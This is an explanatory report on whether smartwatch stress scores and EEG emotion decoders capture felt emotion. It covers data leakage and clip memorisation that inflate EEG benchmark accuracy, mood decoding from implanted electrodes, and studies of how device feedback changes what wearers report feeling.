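Watches sometimes measure the body inaccurately. A post on an enthusiasts' blog, the5krunner's *62 Garmin Devices Failed to Track HRV Accurately Against a Clinical ECG* (2026), argues that most readings of heart rate variability taken during daily activity are too noisy to interpret. If so, noise must hide part of any link between the stress score and felt stress. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Body Battery also relies on heart rate and its variability, and its association with tiredness was about three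 times as strong as the stress score's association with felt stress.

The students' answers have weaknesses too. A single question cannot cover everything people mean by stress, and students may have used the word differently. But their answers about sleep, given on the same seven-point scale, did correspond to the watch's measurements, so they can't have answered carelessly most of the time. There is also a limit to what a pulse could show about a feeling. Maria might later admit that she had been stressed all along, which would be a better reason to doubt her first answer than a fast heartbeat, since a fast heartbeat has many other possible causes.

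There is direct evidence that the body can be activated when a person doesn't feel stressed. Siepe and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Guan and colleagues, in which people wore the Vivosmart 4 when they received a vaccine. Heart rate and stress scores stayed raised for some time afterwards, even in people who reported no side effects, presumably because their immune systems were responding without their noticing. The watch arguably wasn't wrong about these people, but it would be strange to say that they were unknowingly stressed in the sense in which people complain of stress at work.

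The best explanation is therefore that "stress" refers to two different things, and that measurement problems make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* says "It may often be wrong". That goes further than the paper, which says the results do not imply that the score is incorrect. The university also writes that when watches indicated stress, their owners "rarely reported feeling stressed". But these students rarely reported much stress at any time, and even a fairly good detector of a rare state gives mostly false alarms.

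Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, says more carefully in the same article that the watch's data are "not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress". A wearer who treats the score as a measure of felt stress will be misled even if every reading is accurate.

### The case for measuring bodily load

TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert, and I can tell you the "useless smartwatch"* argues that Garmin's score refers to physiological stress and that the watch was never designed to record mood. Its writer adds that WHOOP's app described its own stress score the same way, although the description came from the app's chatbot. On this view, the mismatch Siepe and colleagues found may be real, but there was no reason to expect the score to match felt stress.

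This defence is better than it may sound. People usually can't feel high blood pressure, and nobody thinks a blood pressure cuff is broken because the patient feels well. People's bodies could likewise be under a load that they don't notice but that harms their health over the years. If so, a score that only matched what people already felt would be less useful than one that gave them new information.

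Doctors trust blood pressure readings partly because high readings predict strokes and heart attacks, and because lowering the pressure prevents some of them. There is much less evidence of this kind for stress scores, and most of it concerns heart rate variability rather than any watch's score. Firstbeat cites studies that link higher variability to lower mortality. *Investigating the Associations of Self-Rated Health* (Jarczok, Kleber and colleagues, 2015) found that employees' ratings of their own health were more strongly associated with variability than with inflammatory markers. This cross-sectional study measured everyone at one time, so it cannot show whether low variability comes before or after poor health.

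For the score itself, Firstbeat reports that its measures during sleep correlated at 0.40 to 0.50 with hospital workers' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, after waking. This is encouraging, but the measures were taken at night, when people lie still and sensors work best. An afternoon score also reflects posture and the time of day. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, which also used the Vivosmart 4, acknowledges such residual effects. Changes in posture and time of day are not considered harmful to the heart, so a defence of the score has to separate harmful load from ordinary activation.

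A convincing test would follow people for years to see whether those whose scores rise above their own usual level later have more illness or higher blood pressure. The score would have to predict this better than resting heart rate, sleep and exercise, which watches already record. It would also have to do so among people who say they feel fine, because the claim is that load matters even when unfelt. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, which used part of this design, measured hospital employees repeatedly and found that when their felt stress rose above its usual level, their well-being tended to fall afterwards. That result supports asking people how they feel. A similar study could also record the watch's score and test whether adding it to the questionnaire improves the prediction.

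Researchers would also need to show that lowering the score benefits the wearer. A lower score after a breathing exercise would not be enough, because slow breathing changes heart rate variability directly. The heart speeds up on each in-breath and slows down on each out-breath, so the score could improve without any lasting change in the load on the body.

The defence is harder to maintain because Firstbeat's own white paper supports the method partly with correlations between its measures and what people feel. In one study, people who were more content at work had lower stress by the Firstbeat method, with correlations of −0.40 and −0.51 on two workdays. These studies appear to compare different people over a whole day, so they do not contradict the moment-by-moment results from Leiden. But since Firstbeat uses agreement with feelings to support the score, disagreement has to count as evidence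 against it.

### What companies tell wearers

The defence also depends on buyers knowing which kind of stress the score measures. Some makers explain this quite clearly. Garmin's *Stress Tracking* calls stress an "elevated physiological state", says the data cannot show why it occurs, and gives the thrill of a first date as a possible cause.

The same page then fails to keep to this distinction. It says that the chart's colours identify "stressed and relaxed states", and that some watches can alert the wearer when the score is unusually high and encourage them to relax with a breathing exercise. It advises wearers to offset "these draining experiences" whatever their cause, which apparently includes enjoyable ones such as a thrilling first date. Garmin's manual adds that the score can help people "identify stressful moments", which most readers will take to mean moments when they felt stressed.

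Google's name for its Fitbit feature, "Body Response", is a little better, and Google describes these responses as moments of "physical stress or excitement". But in the same article, a Google employee says that the body can't tell a promotion from lost car keys and "just knows it's stressed". Google's *7 ways to stress less with Fitbit* says that an alert "could be stress" and may follow something positive, yet asks wearers to log how they felt during "the stressful event". Fitbit's definition of stress, the body's "physical and emotional response" to everyday demands, covers both bodily and felt stress.

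The makers' wording does not separate physiological stress from felt stress. The caveats are mostly in the explanatory pages, but wearers see the word "stress" on their wrists all day, and some people will believe it over their own feelings. *Why we should stress about stress scores* (2025) calls for better terminology and more transparency. A label such as "activation" would be an easy first step, and Garmin could otherwise defend its score as it does now.

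## Emotion decoding from brain signals

A pulse is at best indirect evidence of how someone feels. Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity from outside the head, and some researchers report that their programs recognise emotions from it with well over 90% accuracy. Under stricter tests, such programs do much worse, and on some data they do no better than guessing.

### What counts as decoding

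Decoding an emotion means predicting an emotional state from measured signals, most often brain signals, in data not used to build the model. The use of new data distinguishes decoding from correlation. In *An Amygdala-Hippocampus Subnetwork that Encodes Variation in Human Mood*, Kirkby, Luongo and colleagues used electrodes inside people's heads to find a brain network whose activity correlated with the mood they reported over several days. Such a finding can be sound, but it describes recordings the researchers already have. If researchers compare 500 brain signals with a dozen mood reports, about 25 signals will pass the usual 5% test of significance by chance alone. To show decoding, they have to fix a rule and then use it to predict reports they didn't use to choose it.

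Decoding an emotion also reveals much less than reading a thought would. A program trained on the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" can only output one of those three. If Maria is furious about her rent, the correct output is "negative", which gives no information about the rent.

A program can also seem to decode emotions when it only recognises which film a person is watching. If researchers label every viewing of a sad film "sad", a program that recognises the film will match the label every time, even when the viewer is bored.

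Like a wristband's program, a decoder therefore needs testing on a new day, and on new people unless it is meant only for wearers who have trained it. It also needs testing with new films or other stimuli.

Researchers also have to report the score expected from guessing. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) does this for FACED, a dataset in which 123 people watched 28 clips chosen to evoke nine emotional states. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates for each emotion, so a program that ignores the recording scores one ninth, or about 11%. The test data consists of 1,932 ten-second pieces from 644 viewings (23 people times 28 clips), and the paper warns against treating the three pieces from one viewing as independent. None of the 23 people are in the training data, but they watched the same clips as the people who are.

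### How EEG decoding works

In SEED, one of the two most widely used datasets, 15 people wore caps with 62 electrodes while they watched film clips. As with wrist signals, software cleans the recording and cuts it into windows. The noise here comes from mains hum, blinks and muscle activity. The software then measures the signal's strength at each electrode in five frequency bands, from slow "delta" waves of about 1 to 4 cycles per second to fast "gamma" waves above 30.

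A common measure of strength is differential entropy. If the signal in one band follows a normal distribution with variance σ², it is:

DE = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

Doubling the variance adds about 0.35, whatever the starting level. With 62 electrodes and five bands, each window gives the classifier 310 numbers.

Software often removes blinks with independent component analysis, which splits the recording into separate sources so that those resembling eye or muscle activity can be discarded. In its standard form, the method can separate at most as many sources as there are electrodes, so with a four-electrode headband, a blink may stay mixed with brain activity. Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, add that consumer headsets usually record a poorer signal than research equipment, and that dry electrodes usually do worse than gel ones.

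Headbands tend to have electrodes on the forehead because there is no hair in the way, but electrodes there are prone to interference from the eyes and muscles. The front of the eyeball is electrically positive relative to the back, so blinks and glances change the voltage on the forehead, often by more than the brain does. Frowning and clenching the jaw produce fast electrical activity that overlaps with the higher EEG bands.

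These disturbances can even improve a decoder's score. People frown when they are annoyed and may blink less when they are absorbed in a film, so a headband could get some emotions right by detecting facial expressions, without using any brain activity. Such a device might still be useful.

### Why cutting up a clip inflates accuracy

Suppose a person watches four clips, and the software cuts each recording into four pieces. One electrode's reading rises slowly during the session because the gel is drying, regardless of what the person feels.

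| Clip | Label | Readings in successive pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pleasant | 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 |
| 2 | Unpleasant | 10.4, 10.5, 10.6, 10.7 |
| 3 | Pleasant | 10.8, 10.9, 11.0, 11.1 |
| 4 | Unpleasant | 11.2, 11.3, 11.4, 11.5 |

A simple program gives each new piece the label of the training piece with the closest reading. If the researchers test it on the second piece of every clip and train it on the rest, it labels all four test pieces correctly. The piece that reads 10.9, for example, is closest to 10.8 and 11.0, which come from the same clip and have the same label. If they leave all of clip 3 out of training, the closest readings always come from clips 2 and 4, and the program mislabels all four pieces of clip 3. With the clips in another order, it might label them correctly, but only by luck.

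Real recordings behave in a similar way. According to *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), segments recorded close together in time share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and background brain state. It advises researchers to split data by session, block or person.

Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, measured the size of this effect on DEAP, the other standard dataset. In DEAP, 32 people watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated how they felt. The team trained a simple classifier for each person to tell pleasant from unpleasant. With whole videos, it was right about 53% of the time. When the team cut each video into six pieces and divided the pieces at random between training and testing, accuracy rose above 90%, and with 60 pieces it was nearly 100%. When they kept all the pieces of a video together in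 either training or testing, accuracy stayed at about 52% regardless of the number of pieces.

The team then put an EEG cap on a watermelon, recorded it for over an hour, and gave random labels to 40 one-minute stretches of the recording. Accuracy rose in the same way when they split pieces of the recording at random, although a watermelon has no emotions to decode. Another mistake, using the test data to tune the program's settings, raised accuracy on the watermelon data from 50.5% to 77.6%.

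Khan and colleagues also reviewed 101 studies of DEAP, mostly highly cited ones, and judged that 58 had split the pieces wrongly. They relied largely on the papers' own descriptions, so some of these judgements may be mistaken. But even if a third were, a large part of the literature on DEAP would have accuracy figures that are almost uninformative about emotion.

### Recognising the film instead of the emotion

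Keeping each person's recordings together prevents this leak, but the people in the test data may still be watching clips that the program saw responses to in training. In SEED and FACED, the researchers chose an emotion for each clip in advance, so a program can get the label by recognising the clip. It can do this even for a new person because a sudden cut or a loud noise produces similar brain responses in many viewers at the same moment.

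In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) tested three published methods, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST, which all learn by making recordings of different people watching the same clip look alike. They trained a simple classifier to identify the clip from new people's recordings after each method had processed them. On the SEED dataset, random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time, and guessing with perfect knowledge of the emotion alone would be right 20% of the time, because each emotion has five clips. The classifier was right 40% of the time with CLISA and 44% with DAEST, so both methods had captured much more about the clips than their emotion.

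The researchers then tested the methods on clips they had not used to train the final classifier. The table gives balanced accuracy for telling positive from negative clips in FACED, where guessing should score 50%.

| Method | New people, familiar clips | New people, new clips | New people, new clips, after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
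| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

The last column shows why researchers should measure the chance level instead of assuming it. Shuffled labels contain no information about emotion, yet methods trained on them scored about 60%, because they save a version of the program at each stage of training and keep the one that does best on the test data. On new clips, CLISA and DAEST did no better when trained on real labels than on shuffled ones. MSHCL did about 16 points better, which is evidence that some of what it learned carries over to new clips.

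After correcting for this effect, Xu and Plataniotis found that accuracy fell by 2 to 44 points when the clips were new. On SEED, it fell by about 12 points for both CLISA and DAEST. (They left MSHCL out of the SEED test because their rerun reached only 48%, compared with the published 89.3%.) They consider these losses a minimum because an earlier stage of each program had trained on all the clips.

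They attribute the lost accuracy to memorisation, which may be slightly too strong. Negative clips differ from one another, so a program that has learned how people respond to a funeral scene may fail on a disgusting one without having memorised anything. Either way, a score on familiar clips is a poor guide to how well a headband would work when its wearer is arguing with a colleague.

Researchers commonly save many versions of a model during training and keep the most accurate. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured the effect of this practice on the SEED dataset. Choosing from 80 saved versions instead of 5 raised one model's accuracy by 6.2 points on the clips used for choosing. On other clips from the same session, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. In a second experiment, which tested people on a different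 session from the one used for training, 4.5 of the 8.1 points gained carried over to other clips. Some of the gain can therefore be real, but getting it required the correct answers from the session being tested, which a headband in ordinary use doesn't have.

### Current results on new people

*LibEER* (2024) reruns published methods under one set of rules and chooses the final version of each using data separate from the test data. Its best accuracy on new people in SEED is 64.4%, where guessing among three emotions would score about 33%. The same method had a published accuracy of 95.7% and reached 90.2% when LibEER followed the original set-up, so most of the drop came from the change of rules rather than a faulty rerun. Some of the drop may be due to less training data, since LibEER set people aside for choosing the final version and used only one of SEED's three sessions.

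On the DEAP dataset, the highest accuracies for people not in the training data were 57.8% for valence and 51.5% for arousal, with two classes each. About 59% of DEAP's arousal ratings are high at the usual cut-off, so always answering "high" would probably have been more accurate for arousal than any of the methods.

Kukhilava and colleagues ran four common models on new people and compared them with a program that always gives the answer most common in the training data:

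| Dataset | Task | Best model | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Three emotions | 55% | 34% |
| SEED-IV | Four emotions | 45% | 31% |
| DEAP | High or low valence | 53% | 57% |
| DEAP | High or low arousal | 57% | 59% |
| MAHNOB-HCI | High or low valence | 57% | 55% |
| MAHNOB-HCI | High or low arousal | 54% | 34% |

The large gain for arousal on MAHNOB-HCI is misleading. There are only two answers, so if one is right 34% of the time, always giving the other would be right 66% of the time, beating the best model.

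The models do clearly better on SEED and SEED-IV than on DEAP. LibEER attributes this to SEED's better labels. The work on film recognition suggests another explanation is that the models recognise the clips. This would help on SEED, where each clip has a fixed label, but less on DEAP, where the labels come from each viewer's own ratings and two people can rate the same clip differently. Both explanations may be partly right, but the DEAP results are more relevant to a device marketed as detecting how its wearer feels.

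Large models pretrained on many EEG recordings still do not decode emotion reliably. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), the best of these models scores 0.54 on SEED, where guessing would score 0.33. On SEED-VII, which has seven emotions, the best score is 0.19, and guessing would score 0.14.

Training on the wearer may help more. In LibEER's tests on new clips from people whose other recordings were in the training data, the best method reached 82.6% on SEED. This is the most encouraging EEG result among these benchmarks, because neither cutting up clips nor memorising them can explain it. But new clips can still resemble old ones. If the neutral clips are documentaries and the pleasant ones comedies, a program could learn to tell the two kinds of film apart. On DEAP, where people rated their own feelings, the best result for valence was only 59.2%, hardly better than for new people.

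### Mood predicted from electrodes inside the brain

Researchers can rule out the possibility that a model is recognizing a film rather than an emotion by testing people who aren't watching anything. Kragel, Knodt and colleagues (2016) did this with brain scans in *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*. They took models trained to distinguish emotions evoked in experiments and applied them to people at rest. The models' output predicted the feelings these people reported. This is good evidence that the brain contains decodable information about emotion, but brain scanners of this kind aren't wearable.

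The strongest case for decoding mood over days comes from a 2018 study by Omid Sani and colleagues in *Nature Biotechnology*. The seven participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. According to USC Viterbi's *Researchers Decode Mood from Human Brain Signals* (2018), they reported their mood on a tablet by answering 24 questions, each time choosing one of seven buttons between two opposites, such as "depressed" and "happy".

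Maryam Shanechi, the engineer who led the decoding work, describes the method in *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity*. The team took more than three years to find seven suitable patients. Each patient gave "a dozen or so" mood reports over several days, so the total was probably 80 to 90.

With hundreds of signals and only a dozen mood reports, many formulas could fit the data perfectly but fail to predict new reports. The team therefore used an algorithm to find a few brain regions that best predicted mood, compressed their activity into a few numbers describing the brain's overall state, and related only those numbers to mood. They tested the decoder by training it on all but one of a patient's reports, predicting the missing report from brain activity, and repeating this for every report. The predictions matched reported mood in all seven patients,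 and the chosen regions were consistently in the limbic system, which earlier research had linked to emotion.

This is much closer to what people mean by decoding a feeling than most of the EEG results are, because the labels were the patients' own reports and there was no film for the decoder to recognise. But the team built a separate decoder for each patient, so the study provides no evidence that a decoder works on a new person. The training data also usually included reports from both before and after the one to be predicted. If a patient's mood and brain signals both changed steadily during the hospital stay, for example as they recovered from surgery, this test alone might not show whether the two were linked or only changed over the same period. A stricter test would be to train the decoder on the first days and predict mood on the last.

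Later studies have used implanted electrodes to track depression. The review *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* describes work from 2021 by Scangos and colleagues, in which fast activity in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, revealed severe symptoms with an average accuracy of 77%. In a study of three patients described in *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, depression was milder when there was less slow activity and more fast activity across prefrontal regions. (The aim of such work is to guide brain stimulation, a treatment that goes well beyond sensing.)

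A headband company could copy parts of the study design used by Sani and colleagues by training a decoder for each wearer on that person's own mood reports and recordings from many days. Completing a dozen short questionnaires would be a small burden for a customer.

A headband does not record the same signal as implanted electrodes. Electrodes on the scalp pick up mainly activity near the surface of the brain, and the skull weakens and blurs it, so a headband has little access to the amygdala or other deep limbic regions. Prefrontal regions are just behind the forehead, but the fast activity associated with milder depression is hard to measure there from outside the skull because it overlaps with the electrical activity of the forehead muscles. Implanted electrodes also stay in place for days, while a headband sits slightly differently each time someone puts it on.

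### A consumer claim and the published evidence

Companies were selling mood-reading headsets well before these problems were solved. *Wired Emotions* (Steinert and Friedrich, 2019) describes Mico, a headphone from the Japanese company Neurowear that "selects music based on the mood of the wearer". The source for this description is Neurowear. To support the claim, the company would have to compare the headphone's readings with what wearers say they feel, and its song choices with random ones.

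There is published evidence about another consumer headset, the Emotiv EPOC, which has 14 electrodes. Researchers used it to record two of the datasets that Kukhilava and colleagues tested on new people:

| Dataset | Participants | Task | Best model | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGOS | 40 | High or low valence | 55% | 56% |
| AMIGOS | 40 | High or low arousal | 60% | 66% |
| DREAMER | 23 | High or low valence | 60% | 59% |
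| DREAMER | 23 | High or low arousal | 48% | 52% |

In three of the four comparisons, always giving the same answer was more accurate than the best model, and in the fourth the model was ahead by one point. Some models beat random guessing on other measures, such as the F1 score, but not consistently.

These results don't prove that Mico fails, because they come from a different headset and from models built by researchers, and Neurowear may have better software. But the participants sat still and watched clips chosen to arouse emotion, and recognising emotion in those conditions is much easier than recognising the mood of somebody on a train. It would be surprising if a headphone with fewer sensors did better there, especially while the listener was chewing gum.

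Steinert and Friedrich are more optimistic about the technology. They acknowledge that it does not yet work smoothly in most real situations, but expect many of its proposed uses to become possible eventually. They cite reports of EEG methods that recognise positive and negative states with high accuracy, including one that its developers propose to use in wearables. Such reports are weak support unless the tests kept all the data from each clip together and used clips that were not in the training data. A company could make a far better case by collecting wearers' mood reports for a week, then using the decoder without further changes to predict the next week's reports from a headband that they take off and put back on every day.

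## What happens when a device tells people how they feel

A wearable's reading can change how people feel, or what they believe about their feelings, even when it is inaccurate. Even a small effect would matter, because about 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Leiden University. *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence, from a survey followed by an experiment.

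### "Alert and engaged" or "stressed"

The survey asked 188 people what they would like a device to track automatically. Many wanted stress or emotion tracking and expected it to measure their emotional experiences objectively. Hollis's doctoral thesis, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’* (2018), reports that respondents who wanted to track calories or their use of time mostly hoped to reach a goal or improve, while those who chose stress or emotion more often wanted to understand themselves. One wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions", and someone who buys a device for that reason is likely to believe its readings.

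In the experiment, 64 people received feedback based on their skin conductance. The equipment, which Hollis reused in the thesis, was a sensor held between thumb and forefinger and a smartwatch that vibrated when conductance rose. The researchers told one group that the feedback showed when they were "alert and engaged" and another that it showed when they were "stressed". They gave a third group no interpretation. The description significantly influenced how participants rated their own emotions. ("Significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect could still be small.)

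Skin conductance does not show whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, so that part came from the researchers' words. The participants did not necessarily come to believe something false. A person can be alert and stressed at once, as many people were during the stress task in WESAD, and the words may have drawn attention to one real part of a mixed state.

Hollis and colleagues found that participants deferred to the device even though they described ways of testing whether it was right. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. This belief is partly right, since the sensor detects sweating too slight for anyone to feel, but it doesn't follow that the sensor also detects emotions the person isn't aware of.

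### Copying the screen or listening to the body

Simpler feedback also changes what people report. *In Sync* (van Dijk, Westerink and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which people did 20 one-minute tasks. Half were mildly stressful, such as mental arithmetic, and half were relaxing, such as watching a video of a quiet beach. One group saw a live graph of their heart rate. A second saw a graph that the researchers said showed their stress level. A third wore the sensors but saw no data. After each task, everyone rated how stressed they had felt. Among the 66 people whose data the team analysed, the ratings followed heart rate more closely in the groups that saw a graph.

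The graph may have made people more aware of their bodies, or they may have based their ratings on what it showed. Van Dijk and colleagues could not tell which, and proposed a test with false graphs. If people copy the screen, their ratings should follow the false graph. If the graph only makes them more attentive to their bodies, their ratings should follow their actual heart activity or not change at all.

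Els Kersten, who had published the first study as van Dijk, later ran such a test, described in ioplus' *Stress trackers are fine, but we rather rely on our feelings* (2018). People who saw a graph of something other than their own heart rate also gave ratings closer to what their bodies were doing, with almost the same effect as a real graph. Kersten concludes that feedback encourages people to listen to their bodies. This is good evidence against the idea that people simply copied the graph, unless the false graph also rose during the arithmetic and fell during the beach video. In that case, people could have copied it and still ended up closer to their own heart rate.

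In another of Kersten's experiments, about 120 people saw a graph that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and they relied much more on their own judgement than on the graph. When 27 people took a stress tracker home for three weeks, many distrusted its readings and most stopped using it early.

Kersten's results are compatible with those of Hollis and colleagues, because people can rely mostly on their own judgement and still let a device shift it somewhat. People who distrust a tracker also tend to stop wearing it, so long-term owners may defer to it more than the average study participant does.

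### Whether stress alerts cause stress

Hollis describes a 2013 study by MacLean and colleagues in which people who received stress feedback rated themselves as more stressed than people who did not. Van Dijk and colleagues found no such increase on average. But among their participants who believed they were seeing a graph of their stress, those who tend to be frightened by bodily sensations reported more stress. Each extra point on a questionnaire about this tendency was associated with 0.25 points more stress on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.05 in the group that saw no data.

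This warning for anxious people is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Judging by the paper's confidence intervals, the gap of 0.20 between the groups has a margin of error of about 0.24 either way, so it could be due to chance. The same caution applies to a more hopeful result. When they had no feedback, people who see themselves as tense and easily upset reported more stress than others, but the difference was unclear when they had feedback. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that the graph may have reassured them by showing that their bodies were reacting less than they expected.

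The thesis by Hollis tested whether a stress tracker's stated purpose changes how it affects users. In the first of its two studies, 139 students took a timed maths test while a watch vibrated whenever their skin conductance rose. Two groups read that the device was meant to reduce stress, and one of them also received advice on breathing. A third group read that it was meant to teach them about themselves, and that "It's okay to feel stressed and you don't need to fix that!" A fourth group read nothing about a goal. Anxiety rose by about 5 points on a scale from 10 to 40, with no significant difference between the groups.

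The wording did affect students' experience of the device. Those in the self-knowledge group felt more successful at what it was for and gave the highest ratings for interest in using it. This makes sense, because for someone trying to lower their stress, every vibration is a small failure. One student hated the buzzing and called it "patronizing", while another liked the reminder to "chill out and breathe". All four groups received the vibrations, so the study can't show whether the vibrations themselves made anyone more anxious.

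In the second study, people logged their moods in an app for 21 days. Their well-being did not differ significantly from that of people who only filled in questionnaires before and after. This suggests that paying attention to their mood every day is fairly harmless for most people, although the participants entered their moods themselves and saw no sensor readings that conflicted with their entries.

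Some people report a benefit. In a two-week pilot with 26 participants, Zwakenberg (2024), in *Exploring Wearable Stress Feedback*, used daily questionnaires and interviews, and the interviews suggested on balance that people coped better. The sample was small and 85% male, so this is only a hint. *The Impact of Real-Time Stress Feedback on Perceived Stress* (De Jong, 2025) still calls the role of wearables in managing stress "underexplored". On present evidence, alerts probably have little effect on most people's stress over a few weeks, and they may upset a minority.

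### Who knows better, the wearer or the watch?

Even an alert that upsets nobody could leave people knowing less about themselves. The argument for this worry runs:

1. People have better access to their feelings than a wrist sensor has.
2. They sometimes defer to the sensor.
3. So a weak reading can displace a better one.

The first premise can hold even though people clearly make mistakes about their own feelings. Hollis reviews several studies of these mistakes. In one, people whose attention was overloaded relied on gender stereotypes to recall how they had felt moments before. In another, women's memories of their moods over the past month reflected their beliefs about menstruation, although their daily logs showed no connection between mood and menstruation.

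These mistakes concern remembered feelings, and a person may know how they feel now but misremember it in a month. The menstruation study even supports the first premise, because it treats the women's daily reports as the correct answer. A device that only stored such reports would correct the error without inferring anything from the body.

A harder case is people who have trouble identifying their emotions, a trait psychologists call alexithymia. Leiden Psychology Blog's *assessing stress a matter of the heart* describes a study in which participants reported more negative emotions when their heart rate variability was low, but only if they were good at labelling and describing emotions. Those who were bad at it reported much the same emotions whether it was low or not. The post interprets the heart data as a sign that they were stressed but didn't report it. That may be right, but heart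 rate variability also falls for reasons unrelated to emotion, and some of these people may have felt no different.

If people who find it hard to identify their emotions do miss their own stress, a vibration that makes them stop and ask what is going on could help them, even if it were often wrong, because a false alarm would distract them only for a moment. A message such as "You are anxious" is riskier, because the people who could gain most from a prompt are also the least able to tell when a label is wrong, which makes them the easiest to mislead.

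The first premise is also more convincing for feelings than for emotions. A friend who hears someone slamming cupboard doors may have better evidence of that person's anger than the person's sincere denial, but a fast pulse recorded by a watch is not, on its own, better evidence than the denial.

Researchers judge the watch by comparing its readings with self-reports, so bad self-reports would make even a good watch look bad. The accuracy figures could therefore understate how well the watch works. But there is also a physiological reason to doubt it, because delight and dread can raise the same signals.

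The conclusion needs one further assumption, which is that people give the reading too much weight. Suppose Maria rates her stress out of 10. Her own rating is typically off by 1 point and the watch's by 3, the two errors are unrelated, and neither leans in one direction. If she gives the watch a weight of *w* and her own judgement the rest, her typical error is:

√( (1 − *w*)² × 1² + *w*² × 3² )

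If she ignores the watch, her typical error is 1. If she gives it a weight of 10%, the error falls to 0.95, so even a poor reading helps slightly when she treats it as a hint. At 20% the error is back to 1, and at 50% it is about 1.6. People can therefore easily trust such readings too much, though this doesn't show that they should ignore them altogether.

Errors in the same direction are worse in the long run than random ones. If the watch labels every kind of arousal "stress", its errors won't cancel out over a month as Maria's own misjudgements roughly do, and she may come to think of herself as a more stressed person than she is.

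### Readings that make themselves true

Suppose Maria is waiting for a job interview, keyed up but fairly cheerful, when her watch vibrates and shows "high stress". She starts to worry that she is too nervous to do well, her heart speeds up, and the next reading is higher. She is now stressed, as the watch shows, partly because the mistaken first reading worried her.

A kinder label might have the opposite effect. Hollis and colleagues suggest that designers could exploit framing, for example by presenting arousal as readiness, and some designers have used false heartbeat feedback to calm people. A device that does this changes feelings as well as reporting them, and its maker should disclose this.

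A reading can also change what people report without changing how they feel. Maria may feel the same as before but answer "stressed" on a questionnaire because she has just seen that reading on her watch. Either way, the watch and the questionnaire agree, and a researcher who compared them would overestimate the watch's accuracy. The experiment by van Dijk and colleagues demonstrates the problem. Heart rate agreed better with felt stress in people who could see their heart rate, although the sensor was the same for everyone.

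Siepe and colleagues found a near-zero association between Garmin's stress score and how stressed students felt. If some of the students looked at the score before answering, that should have raised the agreement, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

A device's accuracy has to be tested, because wearers' impressions of it can mislead. Students in Hollis's maths experiment gave the stress sensor average accuracy ratings between 3.3 and 3.7 out of 5. But people taking a hard maths test expect to be stressed, so a device that vibrated at random might have seemed fairly accurate too.

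A sound test would hide the watch's score until wearers have reported how they feel. Researchers would ask for these reports at random times as well as after alerts, to include stressful moments the watch failed to detect. They could also withhold some alerts at random, and compare how people feel after an alert with how they feel when the watch detected the same thing but gave no alert.

Apps that ask for corrections have the same difficulty. If a company trained its software on wearers' answers after an alert, it would partly be training on the effects of its own alerts.

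### Leaving the interpretation to the wearer

Kirsten Boehner and colleagues argued in 2007 that emotions take shape partly in social situations, as people interpret themselves and one another. On this view, a device should give people something to interpret and let them name the emotion themselves. Most affective computing instead treats an emotion as information that already exists inside a person and that a machine can extract. *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection* (Howell, Devendorf and colleagues, 2018) summarises and builds on Boehner and colleagues' approach.

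Howell and colleagues tested the idea with Ripple, a shirt with three thin stripes on the upper left sleeve. When the wearer's skin conductance suddenly rises, the stripes turn from dark grey to white, then fade back one by one over about nine minutes. The team tried to make the shirt easy to doubt. They kept the detection software crude and used heat-sensitive thread so that sunshine could also change the colour. They added separate buttons to trigger and cancel the display, and told wearers that the change could mean stress or happy excitement.

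Seventeen people wore Ripple for 8 to 20 hours over two days, and for some it worked as intended. One woman, called Alva in the paper, saw her stripes change while she discussed their move with her husband, and they went on to talk about how stressed she was and how he could support her. Another participant was struck by how physical his anger was during a phone call with his internet provider.

Others trusted the shirt far more than its designers wanted, and nobody blamed the temperature for a colour change they didn't want to explain. Erika's stripes stayed grey for the first hour, and she thought, "Oh my God, I have no feelings." Jennifer's shirt rarely changed colour, which she took as confirmation that she was not a very emotional person. In an earlier study with a similar shirt, a father holding his crying baby worried that he had no empathy because the colour did not change. None of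 these conclusions followed, because skin conductance reacts more in some people than in others and does not rise when someone is calm.

Howell and colleagues suggest that the shirt's ambiguity gave it more authority. If a watch displays "You are angry" when its wearer isn't, the wearer can learn to distrust it. A white stripe has no definite meaning, so nothing can prove it wrong, and insecure wearers can read their fears into it. This explanation is believable, but the study had no comparison group with a more definite display. The participants may also have been too polite to tell the researchers that the shirt was meaningless.

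Ambiguous displays also require a lot of interpretation from the wearer. *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (2021), a study of automatic stress tracking in practice, found that users lacked the technical and subject knowledge to make sense of their data and had no community to discuss it with. People who struggle to identify their emotions would probably benefit least from a colour change, because they would still have to work out for themselves what they were feeling.

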